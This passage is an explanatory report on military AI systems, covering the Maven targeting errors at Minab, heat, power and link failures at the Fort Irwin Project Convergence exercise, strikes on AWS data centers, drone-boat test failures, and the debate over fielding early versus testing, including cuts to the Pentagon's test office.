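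A good software check could catch most of the errors in the earlier list of 1,000 entries, 68 of which are wrong. Suppose the software flags 80% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones. It would catch about 54 errors and also flag about 47 correct entries. At half an hour each, analysts would need about 50 hours to review the 101 flagged entries. Fourteen wrong entries would remain among the 899 unflagged ones, an error rate of under 2%, compared with nearly 7% for the full list.

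That is a substantial gain, but it depends on how people handle the flags. If commanders in a hurry approve half of the flagged entries without review, 27 of the 54 detected errors return to the list, and 41 of the original 68 remain. CNN's account suggests that something like this happened in February. Requiring a named analyst to resolve each flag before anyone may strike the target would address this problem directly. The tightened procedures may include such a rule, but this isn't clear from the published accounts.

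The new checks could also increase the over-reliance that Bloomberg's sources described. Before the strike, staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence were mistaken about what it did. Now they would be partly right, and the targets with the 14 errors the software missed would look safer because they had passed a check. Analysts could guard against this by checking a random sample of unflagged targets by hand, which would also let the military estimate how many errors the software misses.

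Maven also cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from a strike list, the database entry stays the same until someone at the DIA changes it. Another headquarters could meanwhile use that entry for another list. The analyst's 2019 note was accurate, but it failed because it did not change the record that planners used.

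## Heat, power, computing and communications in the field

At Minab the computers and networks worked, but the record they carried was wrong. Units closer to the fighting often can't use good data because a battery is flat, a processor is too hot or a radio link is down.

### What the user sees when a support fails

| Support | Common failure | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | The cells are empty, or too hot to charge | The drone stays on the ground or comes back early |
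| Cooling | Heat builds up faster than it escapes | Applications slow down, then the device shuts off |
| Processor | Too many video feeds for one chip | Boxes appear late or the software skips frames |
| Radio or satellite link | Jamming, a ridge or a provider's outage | The video freezes and map symbols stop moving |
| Software updates | The new version never reaches the device | Nothing unusual, but the model misses newer targets |
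| Maintainers | Nobody nearby knows the repair | A small fault keeps the system out of use for days |

A soldier will notice a dead battery and replace it. An outdated model or a frozen map can do more harm because it looks normal. On a frozen map, for example, a symbol that has stopped updating looks the same as a unit that is standing still.

Heat can also reduce performance long before anything shuts off. A processor turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which escapes only while the chip is warmer than the air around it. In a simple model,

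highest steady power = (highest safe chip temperature − air temperature) / thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees a chip warms above the surrounding air for each watt it uses. A chip that can safely reach 85°C and warms by 2°C per watt can run at 30 watts in air at 25°C, but only at 21 watts at 43°C. In a closed case where the sun has heated the air to 60°C, the limit is 12.5 watts. Most processors slow down to stay under the limit, so a recognition model may fall behind the video in hot weather even if it kept up in mild weather.

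### Five supports at 95%

Suppose a system needs a charged battery, cooling, a working processor, a link and current software, and each is available 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all five are available together

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the time. The system is out of action for more than five hours a day, although each support looks reliable by itself.

Failures of power, computing and communications in the field are often linked. Heat can slow the processor, weaken the battery and shut down the satellite terminal at the same time. Jamming can cut a drone's video, block its satellite navigation and stop software updates, while the drone drains its battery circling in search of a signal.

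Now suppose that 10% of hours are very hot. Each support is available 99% of the time in normal hours and 59% in hot ones, so its average is still 95%. All five work together 95% of the time in normal hours (0.99⁵) but only 7% in hot ones (0.59⁵), so a unit fighting on a hot afternoon would rarely have a working system. The overall figure is 86%, higher than the simple product of 77% (0.95⁵), because the failures tend to happen in the same hours.

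Shared causes also weaken backups. Two independent links that each fail 5% of the time would both be down 0.25% of the time. With the hot and normal hours above, both are down 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times as often, and in hot hours both are down 17% of the time. A backup helps much more if it fails for different reasons than the main link, as a buried cable and a satellite terminal usually do.

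### Project Convergence Capstone 6

The US Army encountered many of these failures together at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, from July 20 to 29, 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, which tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit. The 4th Infantry Division supplied most of the troops and fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at Fort Irwin and could choose its own tactics.

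The main item on trial was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command network, which replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) lists its four layers as transport, infrastructure, data and applications. Radios and satellite links carry the information, computers process it, a common data layer stores and shares it, and soldiers use it through applications on phones and tablets. A radio failure can therefore make an application useless even when the application itself has no fault.

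Before the exercise, its director, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, told Breaking Defense (2026) that a recent temperature of 106°F (41°C) added a new aspect to anything involving electronics and communications. During the exercise, servers overheated and empty batteries would not recharge at about 43°C, according to 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. Hürriyet Daily News gives a peak of 50.5°C, citing The Telegraph. Many lithium-ion batteries stop accepting charge above about 45°C to protect their cells, which may explain the charging problem.

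Some Starlink satellite terminals also overheated and passed less data. The Army had kept contractors out of the field, so soldiers soaked T-shirts in ice water and draped them over the antennas, as Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports. A wet shirt can cool an antenna because it blocks the sun and because evaporating one liter of water over an hour removes heat at a rate of about 670 watts. But somebody has to keep wetting the shirt, which uses up water and ice, and wet cloth absorbs some of the radio signal.

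Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who runs the Army's network program, said the Army should try such fixes before it spends four times as much on purpose-built equipment. His point about cost is reasonable, because buying four commercial terminals for the price of one hardened terminal would give a division plenty of spares. However, identical terminals in the same heat will tend to overheat together. The Army is also considering adding cooling equipment to vehicles.

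### Drones, ridges and batteries

DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) gives the fullest account of the drones. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said that Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated if he flew it too long. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was changing the drone's software, hardware and operating procedures. By contrast, the Perimeter 8, a larger hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, worked by day and night.

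Drones also lost contact behind ridges. Small drones commonly use radio waves that travel nearly in straight lines. If an antenna stands on flat ground 1 kilometer from a ridge 100 meters high, a drone on the far side, 3 kilometers from the antenna, has to fly above 300 meters to keep a direct line to it. Scouts sometimes carried the antenna up a hill to restore the link. One of them said that this could expose their position, but that they had had no crashes at Fort Irwin since they began using the antenna.

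Weight limited the power supply. On the first day, scouts tried to carry one drone's case and 11 batteries to an observation post. The climb exhausted them, so they settled on two batteries, which cut the energy available for flying by more than 80%, assuming every battery was full. A vehicle can carry more. In *Could the Army’s light squad vehicle power battlefield drones?*, Williams (2026) reports that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used its light trucks to keep drones running in another exercise. But scouts often have to leave the vehicle behind to stay hidden.

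Some disappointing results came from shared airspace rather than technical failure. Bennett flew the Bolt-M less than half its advertised 12 miles, but the drones shared the sky with the rest of the division and had only short periods to fly, so soldiers chose more flights over longer ones. 凤凰网 reports that in the final assault, five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officials entered the same airspace.

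A drone made by Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to get airborne after a long wait for its battery to charge. Ukrainian soldiers launch drones of similar size in under a minute. Theiss's founder replied that three minutes is normal, that poor training or another firm's radio could cause delays, and that the drones were more than three years old and might have had weak batteries. A spokesman for Teledyne, whose drones the scouts also flew, said the operators had very little time for training. No company staff were present, so nobody could quickly tell whether a problem came from a user's mistake or a broken part.

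The drone problems are weak evidence about AI itself. 凤凰网 reports that soldiers flew without full autonomy or any AI assistance. Anduril told DefenseScoop that the Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but none of the soldiers the outlet interviewed said their drones were on the network. The flights do show that power, cooling and links could fail before a recognition model produced any result, right or wrong.

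### What worked at Fort Irwin

The network also had benefits. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told Axios (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026) that the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions worked well and helped units move and fire faster. Ordinary soldiers found the live location tracking and some AI applications useful, according to DefenseScoop, but complained of fairly frequent connection problems and missing data. One platoon leader, who had only one armored vehicle left, used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing his position. A Shadow drone kept its link when the opposing force tried to jam it.

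Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, who commanded a reconnaissance squadron, needed two-thirds less time to plan a mission and pass it on, according to 凤凰网. Starlink also let him talk directly to soldiers in an operations center across the base without putting up a heavy mast, for the first time in his 19 years of service. Sky News Arabia attributes the two-thirds reduction to military officials, but it appears to be one squadron's experience, with no published count of missions or measure of the plans' quality. Before the exercise, a major in the same division had told The Washington Times (2025) that checks of airspace, troops and weapons before a strike now took seconds, when they could once take 20 minutes.

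Such savings can justify an unreliable system. Suppose planning takes six hours with the old method and two with the new network, and that when the network fails, staff lose an hour before going back to the old method. With 77% availability, planning takes about 3.1 hours on average, roughly half the old time. With 7% availability, as in the hot hours of the earlier example, the average is about 6.6 hours, and staff would do better to start with the old method. The saving also depends on having people who still know the old method.

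There are no public figures on how often each part of NGC2 worked at Fort Irwin. The Army's test command combined soldiers' comments with automatic network records but told DefenseScoop in August that it had no results to share yet. Ellis described the system as functional but not optimized, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Interia Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy* relays reports from two American defense magazines. According to this Polish article, Defense News reported important progress in the command software despite many hardware problems, and National Defense reported that the results are forcing the Army to rethink its power supplies.

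Military devices can overheat at ordinary tropical temperatures. In an exercise on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, NGC2 phones strapped to soldiers' chests overheated at about 32°C, according to Charter97's *WSJ назвала важнейший гаджет для военных США в эпоху дешевых БПЛА* (2026). Connections dropped and some reported locations were wrong. In the same exercise, a sergeant used the digital map to find a landing site for a medical helicopter in about 30 seconds, a task he estimated would have taken several minutes with a paper map.

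The Army has gone ahead with NGC2, and by September it was delivering a basic version to III Armored Corps in Texas, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying command systems, told DefenseScoop that data and applications for higher headquarters are easier to supply than radios and small computers for front-line units. NGC2 may therefore spread first to buildings with air conditioning and steady power, where the faults seen at Fort Irwin are least likely to occur.

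### A distant data center or a computer on the drone

Developers can avoid some of these problems by moving the heavy computing elsewhere. A small device can only run models that fit in its memory. At two bytes per weight, the largest vision model in the test with partly hidden vehicles needs 3.8 gigabytes for its 1.9 billion weights alone, and a language model with 200 billion weights needs 400 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces the language model to 100 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy, but that is still far too much for a small drone.

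Power is less of an obstacle for small AI models. For example, a drone that uses 200 watts to fly can stay up for 30 minutes on a 100-watt-hour battery. Adding a 20-watt computer cuts the flight to about 27 minutes, and the computer's weight shortens it a little more. One large data-center processor can use several times as much power as the whole drone.

Processing video on the drone also greatly reduces the bandwidth it needs. Video might require 5 megabits per second, so a 20-megabit-per-second link can carry video from four drones, or from only one if an overheated terminal slows to a quarter of its normal speed. A drone that runs the recognition model itself and sends ten 200-byte detections a second needs 16 kilobits per second, about 1/300 as much. But an analyst who receives only detections can't see what the model missed. A practical compromise is to send small still images with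 the detections and keep the full video on board until the drone lands.

How much delay matters depends on the task. A drone flying at 25 meters per second covers 12.5 meters while it waits half a second for a distant computer to answer, which is too far in the last moments of an attack. A planner at headquarters would not notice the same delay. Large language models therefore suit data centers or the containers of computers that the Pentagon wants near the front, while last-stage guidance has to run on the drone.

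Models on devices go out of date more easily than models in a data center, because somebody has to deliver each update to the devices. In the earlier camouflage example, where a new disguise appears every 28 days, taking another 7 days to get each update onto the drones would lower average recall from 60% to 50%. A data center can give every connected user the new model at once, but a faulty update would also reach them all.

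A model is exposed to attack whether it runs on a drone or in a data center. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy its model and test camouflage against the copy. An enemy can't easily do this with a model in a data center, but could destroy the model's hardware by bombing the building.

### Strikes on data centers in the Iran war

On March 1, 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-center advisory group, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

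Cloud companies plan for the loss of a data center. AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate facilities, all within 100 kilometers of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Mike Chapple, an information technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that other centers normally take over when one fails, but that losing several may leave too little capacity.

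Suppose three equal zones each run at 60% of capacity. If one fails, the other two can carry the load at 90% each. If two fail, the last would need to run at 180%, so nearly half of the work has to stop or move away. In the Emirates, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones. Placing zones a few dozen kilometers apart protects them well against a fire or a local power cut, but much less against an enemy who can send a drone to each.

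AWS had further disruption in Bahrain later in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had recovered in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. Large collections take time to move, and transferring 100 terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes more than nine days.

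It is uncertain whether the strikes on Amazon's data centers hampered American forces. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The attacks are strong evidence that an enemy can put data centers out of action for months, but they provide no evidence that this stopped a military AI system.

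Data centers built for AI may be easier to hit. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says they are usually far larger than the buildings Iran struck and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Emirati officials have discussed putting them underground or placing drone defenses beside them. An army can also use a data center on another continent, beyond the reach of most drones, but it then depends even more on its communications link.

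### Jamming and satellite outages

Whether a jammer can drown out a drone's control link depends on power and distance. With similar antennas and a clear view, received power falls with the square of the distance. The ratio of noise to control signal at a drone is then

(jammer's power / operator's power) × (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

If an operator and a jammer transmit with equal power from 5 kilometers apart, a drone flying straight from one to the other receives the operator's signal 16 times as strongly as the jamming when it is 1 kilometer from the operator. Once it is 1 kilometer from the jammer, the ratio is reversed. The link therefore tends to work in a demonstration near the launch site and fail near the target. At Fort Irwin, jamming disrupted the drones' video until soldiers flew them higher, out of the jammers' reach.

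Satellite links are harder to jam over a wide area, but one fault at the provider can cut them all off. On July 24, 2025, a software failure in Starlink's network interrupted service worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian forces lost it along the whole front. More Starlink terminals would not have helped, since they all relied on the same network.

### Working without a connection

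NGC2 is supposed to support decisions even when an enemy blocks or slows its links, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. In that earlier exercise, Army engineers placed equipment among the 4th Infantry Division's units to imitate the loss of satellite and mobile-phone links. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* says they can repeat the same conditions exactly, which lets them test whether a new software version copes better with the same outage.

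Units can carry several kinds of link and let software switch between them. NGC2, for example, uses private 5G, satellites and ground radio. If each is down 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three are down at once only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But more links mean more equipment to carry, charge and cool, and every extra transmitter gives the enemy another signal to locate.

Another approach is to keep a copy of the map and records on each device and exchange changes when the link returns. Soldiers can keep working while disconnected, but their copies stop matching. Computer scientists have proved that while a network is split, a system can't both answer every request and guarantee that all its users see the same up-to-date data. An artillery unit that has been cut off for ten minutes may still see a friendly vehicle at its old position. At 30 kilometers an hour, the vehicle could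 be anywhere within 5 kilometers of it. The software could show this area as a circle that grows until the link returns, or it could withhold approval for strikes inside the area, which is safer but slower.

Reconnecting after an outage also causes errors. If one company records a bridge's collapse at 10:00 and another, using outdated information, marks it intact at 10:05, software that keeps only the latest entry will show everyone that the bridge is standing. The software could keep both entries and have a person choose, but after a long outage there may be hundreds of such conflicts.

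Drones need instructions for what to do when the link breaks. Some drones at Fort Irwin could return on their own, which saves the drone but abandons the mission. A drone with last-stage guidance can instead continue toward its target, but the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car drives up.

Finally, people can fall back on voice radio and paper maps. But Freedberg reports in *California wargames show Army's electronic weakness* that units visiting Fort Irwin often lack the technical skills and mental flexibility to fight effectively with backup systems when their networks go down. A sergeant who finds every landing site in 30 seconds on a phone gets little practice with the paper map he will need when the phone overheats. Commanders can switch off the network in training so that soldiers practice the older skill, but that leaves fewer hours to learn the new system.

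## Testing before use and the case for fielding early

Armed forces test new systems to find as many faults as possible before an enemy can exploit them. At Fort Irwin, for example, soldiers found that their antennas overheated. But testing thorough enough to rule out most faults can take so long that some officials and companies would rather field systems early and fix them in use.

### From the laboratory to an operational test

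Engineers often describe maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised and the Pentagon adopted. At level 4, the parts work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 7 it works in the real setting. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked on real missions.

The scale works better for a pump than for a recognition model. A pump that works on one ship will probably work on the next, but a detector might rate a 9 over desert and a 5 over jungle, and retraining could change both ratings. The scale also usually rates one technology at a time, so two parts at level 9 can still fail when connected.

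Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains the main kinds of test in *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026). Contractors, university laboratories and government centers carry out developmental tests, which give feedback on a design before production or deployment. A government test agency runs operational tests. The table also includes demonstrations, which often come between the two.

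| Stage | Who operates the system | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Developers, often with stored data | Whether the system works in new scenes and with live sensors and links |
| Demonstration | Usually the maker's engineers, at a site they know | Whether ordinary users can operate it, and how often it fails |
| Operational test | Ordinary crews, in realistic conditions | How it copes with conditions the testers left out, or with an enemy who adapts |

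A system can pass one stage of testing and fail the next because each stage adds something that can go wrong, such as a radio link or a tired operator. An unreliable system can also pass by luck. One that fails one time in five will get through a single demonstration 80% of the time and three in a row about half the time.

### Approval for stated conditions

A test result applies to the conditions tested, so an approval should state them. An approval for the launcher detector might cover one camera and one software version, used in daylight over farmland without snow, at altitudes of 200 to 500 meters. It should also define failure, because a launcher that the software marks ten seconds late may count as a success for a mapping flight but a failure for an attack.

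The operator then needs a way to tell when the system has left the conditions it was approved for, and instructions for what to do when it has. Telling is hard when only the scenery has changed. A narrow approval is quicker to get than a broad one but less useful, and an enemy who learns that a detector is approved only for daylight will move his launchers at night.

### The number of trials

Suppose an army wants to show that a system fails in fewer than 1% of trials. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. Testers can claim 95% confidence once that chance is no more than 5%:

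0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need 473 trials in total to support the same claim, provided they planned from the start to allow one.

Such a test often rejects good systems. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

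The 299 trials also cover only one set of conditions. Testing every combination of five terrains, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles would take 60 × 299, or 17,940, trials. The system that fails once in 1,000 trials would fail about 18 times in that many, so it would almost certainly fall short in at least one combination. Allowing for some failures would require even more trials.

Testers could instead spread 299 trials over all 60 combinations, about five in each. If the system passed every trial, the result would support a claim about its average failure rate, provided the field has the same mix of conditions as the test. But testers could still miss a combination in which the system often fails. A detector that fails 20% of the time over snowy woodland and nowhere else has a 33% chance of passing all five trials there (0.8⁵).

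Test results may not hold after a software update, because new weights can fix one error and cause another. A test of 18,000 trials takes 180 days at 100 trials a day. The developers who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps on Maven built and tested in 90-day cycles, so they would have replaced the software twice by the end of such a test.

### Ways to need fewer live trials

Testers can lower the total to 5,980 trials by choosing 20 of the 60 combinations so that every terrain is still tested with every kind of weather and every angle, and every kind of weather with every angle. This assumes that no fault depends on a particular combination of all three conditions, such as fog over woodland seen from a low angle.

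Simulation can narrow the search further. A computer can run all 60 combinations thousands of times overnight, and testers can then fly a total of 1,495 live trials in only the five that look worst. This works if those five are also the worst in reality, but a simulator contains only the difficulties its programmers put in.

For that reason, GAO explains, testers need data from live trials to confirm that a simulation represents the real system. This is hard to confirm for rare failures, because fifty live trials without a failure are compatible with a simulated failure rate of 1% but also with any true rate up to about 6%. Live tests also need equipment. To check its simulations of ships defending themselves against missiles, the US Navy uses an old, remotely controlled destroyer, and GAO found no clear plan to replace it.

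Sequential testing saves trials by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an army wants to accept a system that fails 0.2% of the time and reject one that fails 1% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of either mistake. A fixed-length test needs 913 trials, and the system passes with four failures or fewer. In a sequential test, each failure adds ln(0.01 / 0.002), or about 1.61, to a running score, and each success subtracts ln(0.998 / 0.99), or about 0.008. The testers reject the system if the score reaches 2.94 and accept it if the score falls to −2.94.

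Testers can accept the system after 366 trials if it has no failures, and each failure adds about 200 more. Systems at either of the two rates need fewer than 600 trials on average, though one in between can take longer. The method assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of failure stays the same. If the testers fly all the summer trials first, they may accept the system before anyone has tried it in snow. Mixing the conditions at random would avoid this, but snow trials can't be run in summer.

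An army can also test each new version of a recognition model on recordings from old trials, which takes hours instead of months. This doesn't work as well for a drone that steers itself. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the recording doesn't show what its camera would have seen next.

### The drone boats of 2025

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected commands and automatically went idle. Crews worked through the night, towing boats to shore until 9 the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The boats used Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarizes the same report, puts the number that went idle at over a dozen, so 30 may be the total number of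 boats in the exercise.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of safety violations and of misguiding the military. They warned that people could die unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration.

Going idle is a reasonable default for a boat that can't process its commands, but an idle boat is an obstacle. That July, in a test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also reported that a few weeks earlier a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat towing it and throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

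The boats in these accidents came from two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents had several causes, including human error and failed communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Assigning a readiness level to each part would not have revealed the communication problem. A demonstration in April did not reveal it either. The Navy's drone-boat office announced that month that the software controlling BlackSea's boats had performed successfully, and called it a major step forward.

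After the collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. No report attributes these failures to a recognition model, so they are evidence of immature control software and connections.

In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes at length from Anduril's published reply to the press coverage. The company wrote "we do fail … a lot", and said that more than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. It said the boats had to be towed because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. It argued that large events that bring together systems built on different assumptions are the right place for such faults to appear.

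That is a good answer to the criticism that the boats failed at all. Semafor's *Anduril CEO* likewise argues that a company is doing very well if the worst criticism of it is that its products sometimes fail in testing. But this doesn't answer the sailors, who objected both to the fault and to how the company had dealt with the Navy.

The reply also doesn't show how often Anduril's products fail. After two crashes of its Altius drone, a spokesperson told Reuters that the crashes were isolated examples across hundreds of tests and that the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those hours. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril also says that an Army brigade with its Ghost X drone was 300% more effective against the opposing force than units without it. Outsiders can't judge that figure without knowing what the Army measured.

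Drone boats have since done better. In October 2026 a 368-ton vessel using Lattice completed a trial of about three and a half hours near Long Beach that included changes of task and simulated emergencies, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. The article also reports that uncrewed vessels played a role in the Persian Gulf during the Iran war. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* reports an announcement by the shipbuilder HII that two of its drone boats had met the technical goals of a Pentagon prototype project, which included tests in degraded conditions. These are company accounts of successes and don't include a count of failures, but they are consistent with Anduril's claim that developers can fix such problems fairly quickly.

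### The argument for fielding early

The case for fielding early rests partly on Anduril's own drones. The company says that under heavy jamming early in the war in Ukraine, many drones had hit rates of only 10 to 15%, and that its Altius and Ghost struggled too. It kept engineers with Ukrainian units and redesigned Ghost as the Ghost X, which it says later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests. Maven's recognition models followed a similar course in 2022, when developers got the pictures they had lacked of real Russian tanks in snow.

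Wide use also exposes rare faults that trials miss. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions has a 26% chance of appearing in 299 trials. Units that fly 10,000 missions a month will see it about ten times a month.

Slow testing also has drawbacks. GAO found that the Navy plans to have more than half of its new Columbia-class submarines under contract by the time it finishes the first operational tests of the class. When tests come that late, sailors may not learn what a vessel can do until exercises or even its first deployments.

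Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made speed the Pentagon's official policy. In a memo on AI to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo was one of three the department issued on January 9, 2026, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks.

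Anduril argues that an 85% solution today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. This is persuasive for cheap attack drones. If each drone works 85% of the time and they fail independently, at least one of two will work about 98% of the time. But drones that share software can share a fault, as the boats did in May 2025, and then sending more of them doesn't help.

### The argument against

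The claim that failures in trials are useful supports running more trials, but it doesn't by itself support using a system in war after fewer trials. In a trial, engineers usually know what should have happened and can record what did. Footage from combat leaves out the targets that nobody found, so it is a poor guide to how many targets a detector misses.

The case for learning from use also depends on how much harm a failure does and who suffers it. When a reconnaissance drone crashes in a field, the military loses some money and a day's pictures. At Minab, more than 150 people died before the military made dozens of changes to Maven.

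Ukraine's success with drone boats is good evidence for fielding simple boats early, but much weaker evidence for fielding autonomous ones early. Ukraine's boats, which have largely neutralized Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, according to Reuters. The US Navy wants swarms that operate without human command, at up to a few million dollars per boat.

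Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to define measures of "deployment velocity" within 30 days and report on them at least monthly. Measuring speed does no harm if failures are measured too, but managers who have to report only speed have a reason to neglect failures.

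### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Inside the Pentagon, an independent office called DOT&E (short for Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) judges whether weapons work. It approves operational test plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, Military Times, 2025). Former senior defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cut could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

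GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Another published count puts the starting figure at 126. Posts in the area that covers land warfare fell from 19 to 5. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Even with fewer programs to oversee, the office went from about three programs per civilian post before the cuts to nearly four afterward.

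Some removals from the list were routine, because testing had ended or the Pentagon had canceled or merged the program. The gap in oversight is clearer for fast-track programs, which bypass some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 of these, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff told GAO that the armed services could use the fast-track route to avoid tests that the law requires. They also said they had to assess programs outside their expertise, particularly in electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

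GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that stopping a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. There is no public figure for how much sooner the changes got any weapon to soldiers.

GAO reported a greater risk that weapons will reach soldiers with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a testing office with fewer staff will document fewer faults. Outsiders can also see less of its work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026, and that readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is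 a real concern for new reports, but a weak reason to withdraw old ones that anyone could have copied years ago. Two Democratic members of Congress have demanded an explanation, and critics suspect that the aim is to avoid scrutiny as defense spending rises.

The case for early fielding depends on someone counting failures and reporting them to developers. Companies can do much of this themselves, but they have an interest in the result. The cuts weaken the case because they reduced the independent staff who could check whether systems improve in use.

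### The order to adopt Maven

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders and commanders that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it stable, long-term funding and makes it easier for every service to adopt. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the change was due by the end of September. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office within 30 days and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir.

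Maven is probably the best American example of early fielding. Soldiers used it for years in exercises and in support of Ukraine, and repeatedly sent developers back to fix it, before the government decided to adopt it widely. Few military AI systems had a stronger record at that stage.

The letter was poorly timed, however. Feinberg signed it nine days after the strike on the Minab school and weeks before investigators gave their findings to Central Command. After years of Maven's use, some users evidently still didn't know what it checked, since they expected it to catch old intelligence. An operational test could have checked for that misunderstanding by planting a few outdated records in a target list and counting how many the staff found. If 20 records were planted, a staff that caught 80% would miss about four, which is enough to show a problem before a war.

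Meanwhile, adoption has moved faster than work on safeguards. In October, the month Maven opened to the whole Marine Corps, GAO published a review of the Pentagon's Responsible AI program, which The Vanguard USA's *GAO* summarizes. The division in charge of the program had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the program's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The program's working council had stopped meeting in late 2024, before the new emphasis on speed, and resumed in August 2025, so that emphasis doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

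### What Chinese experts say about their own forces

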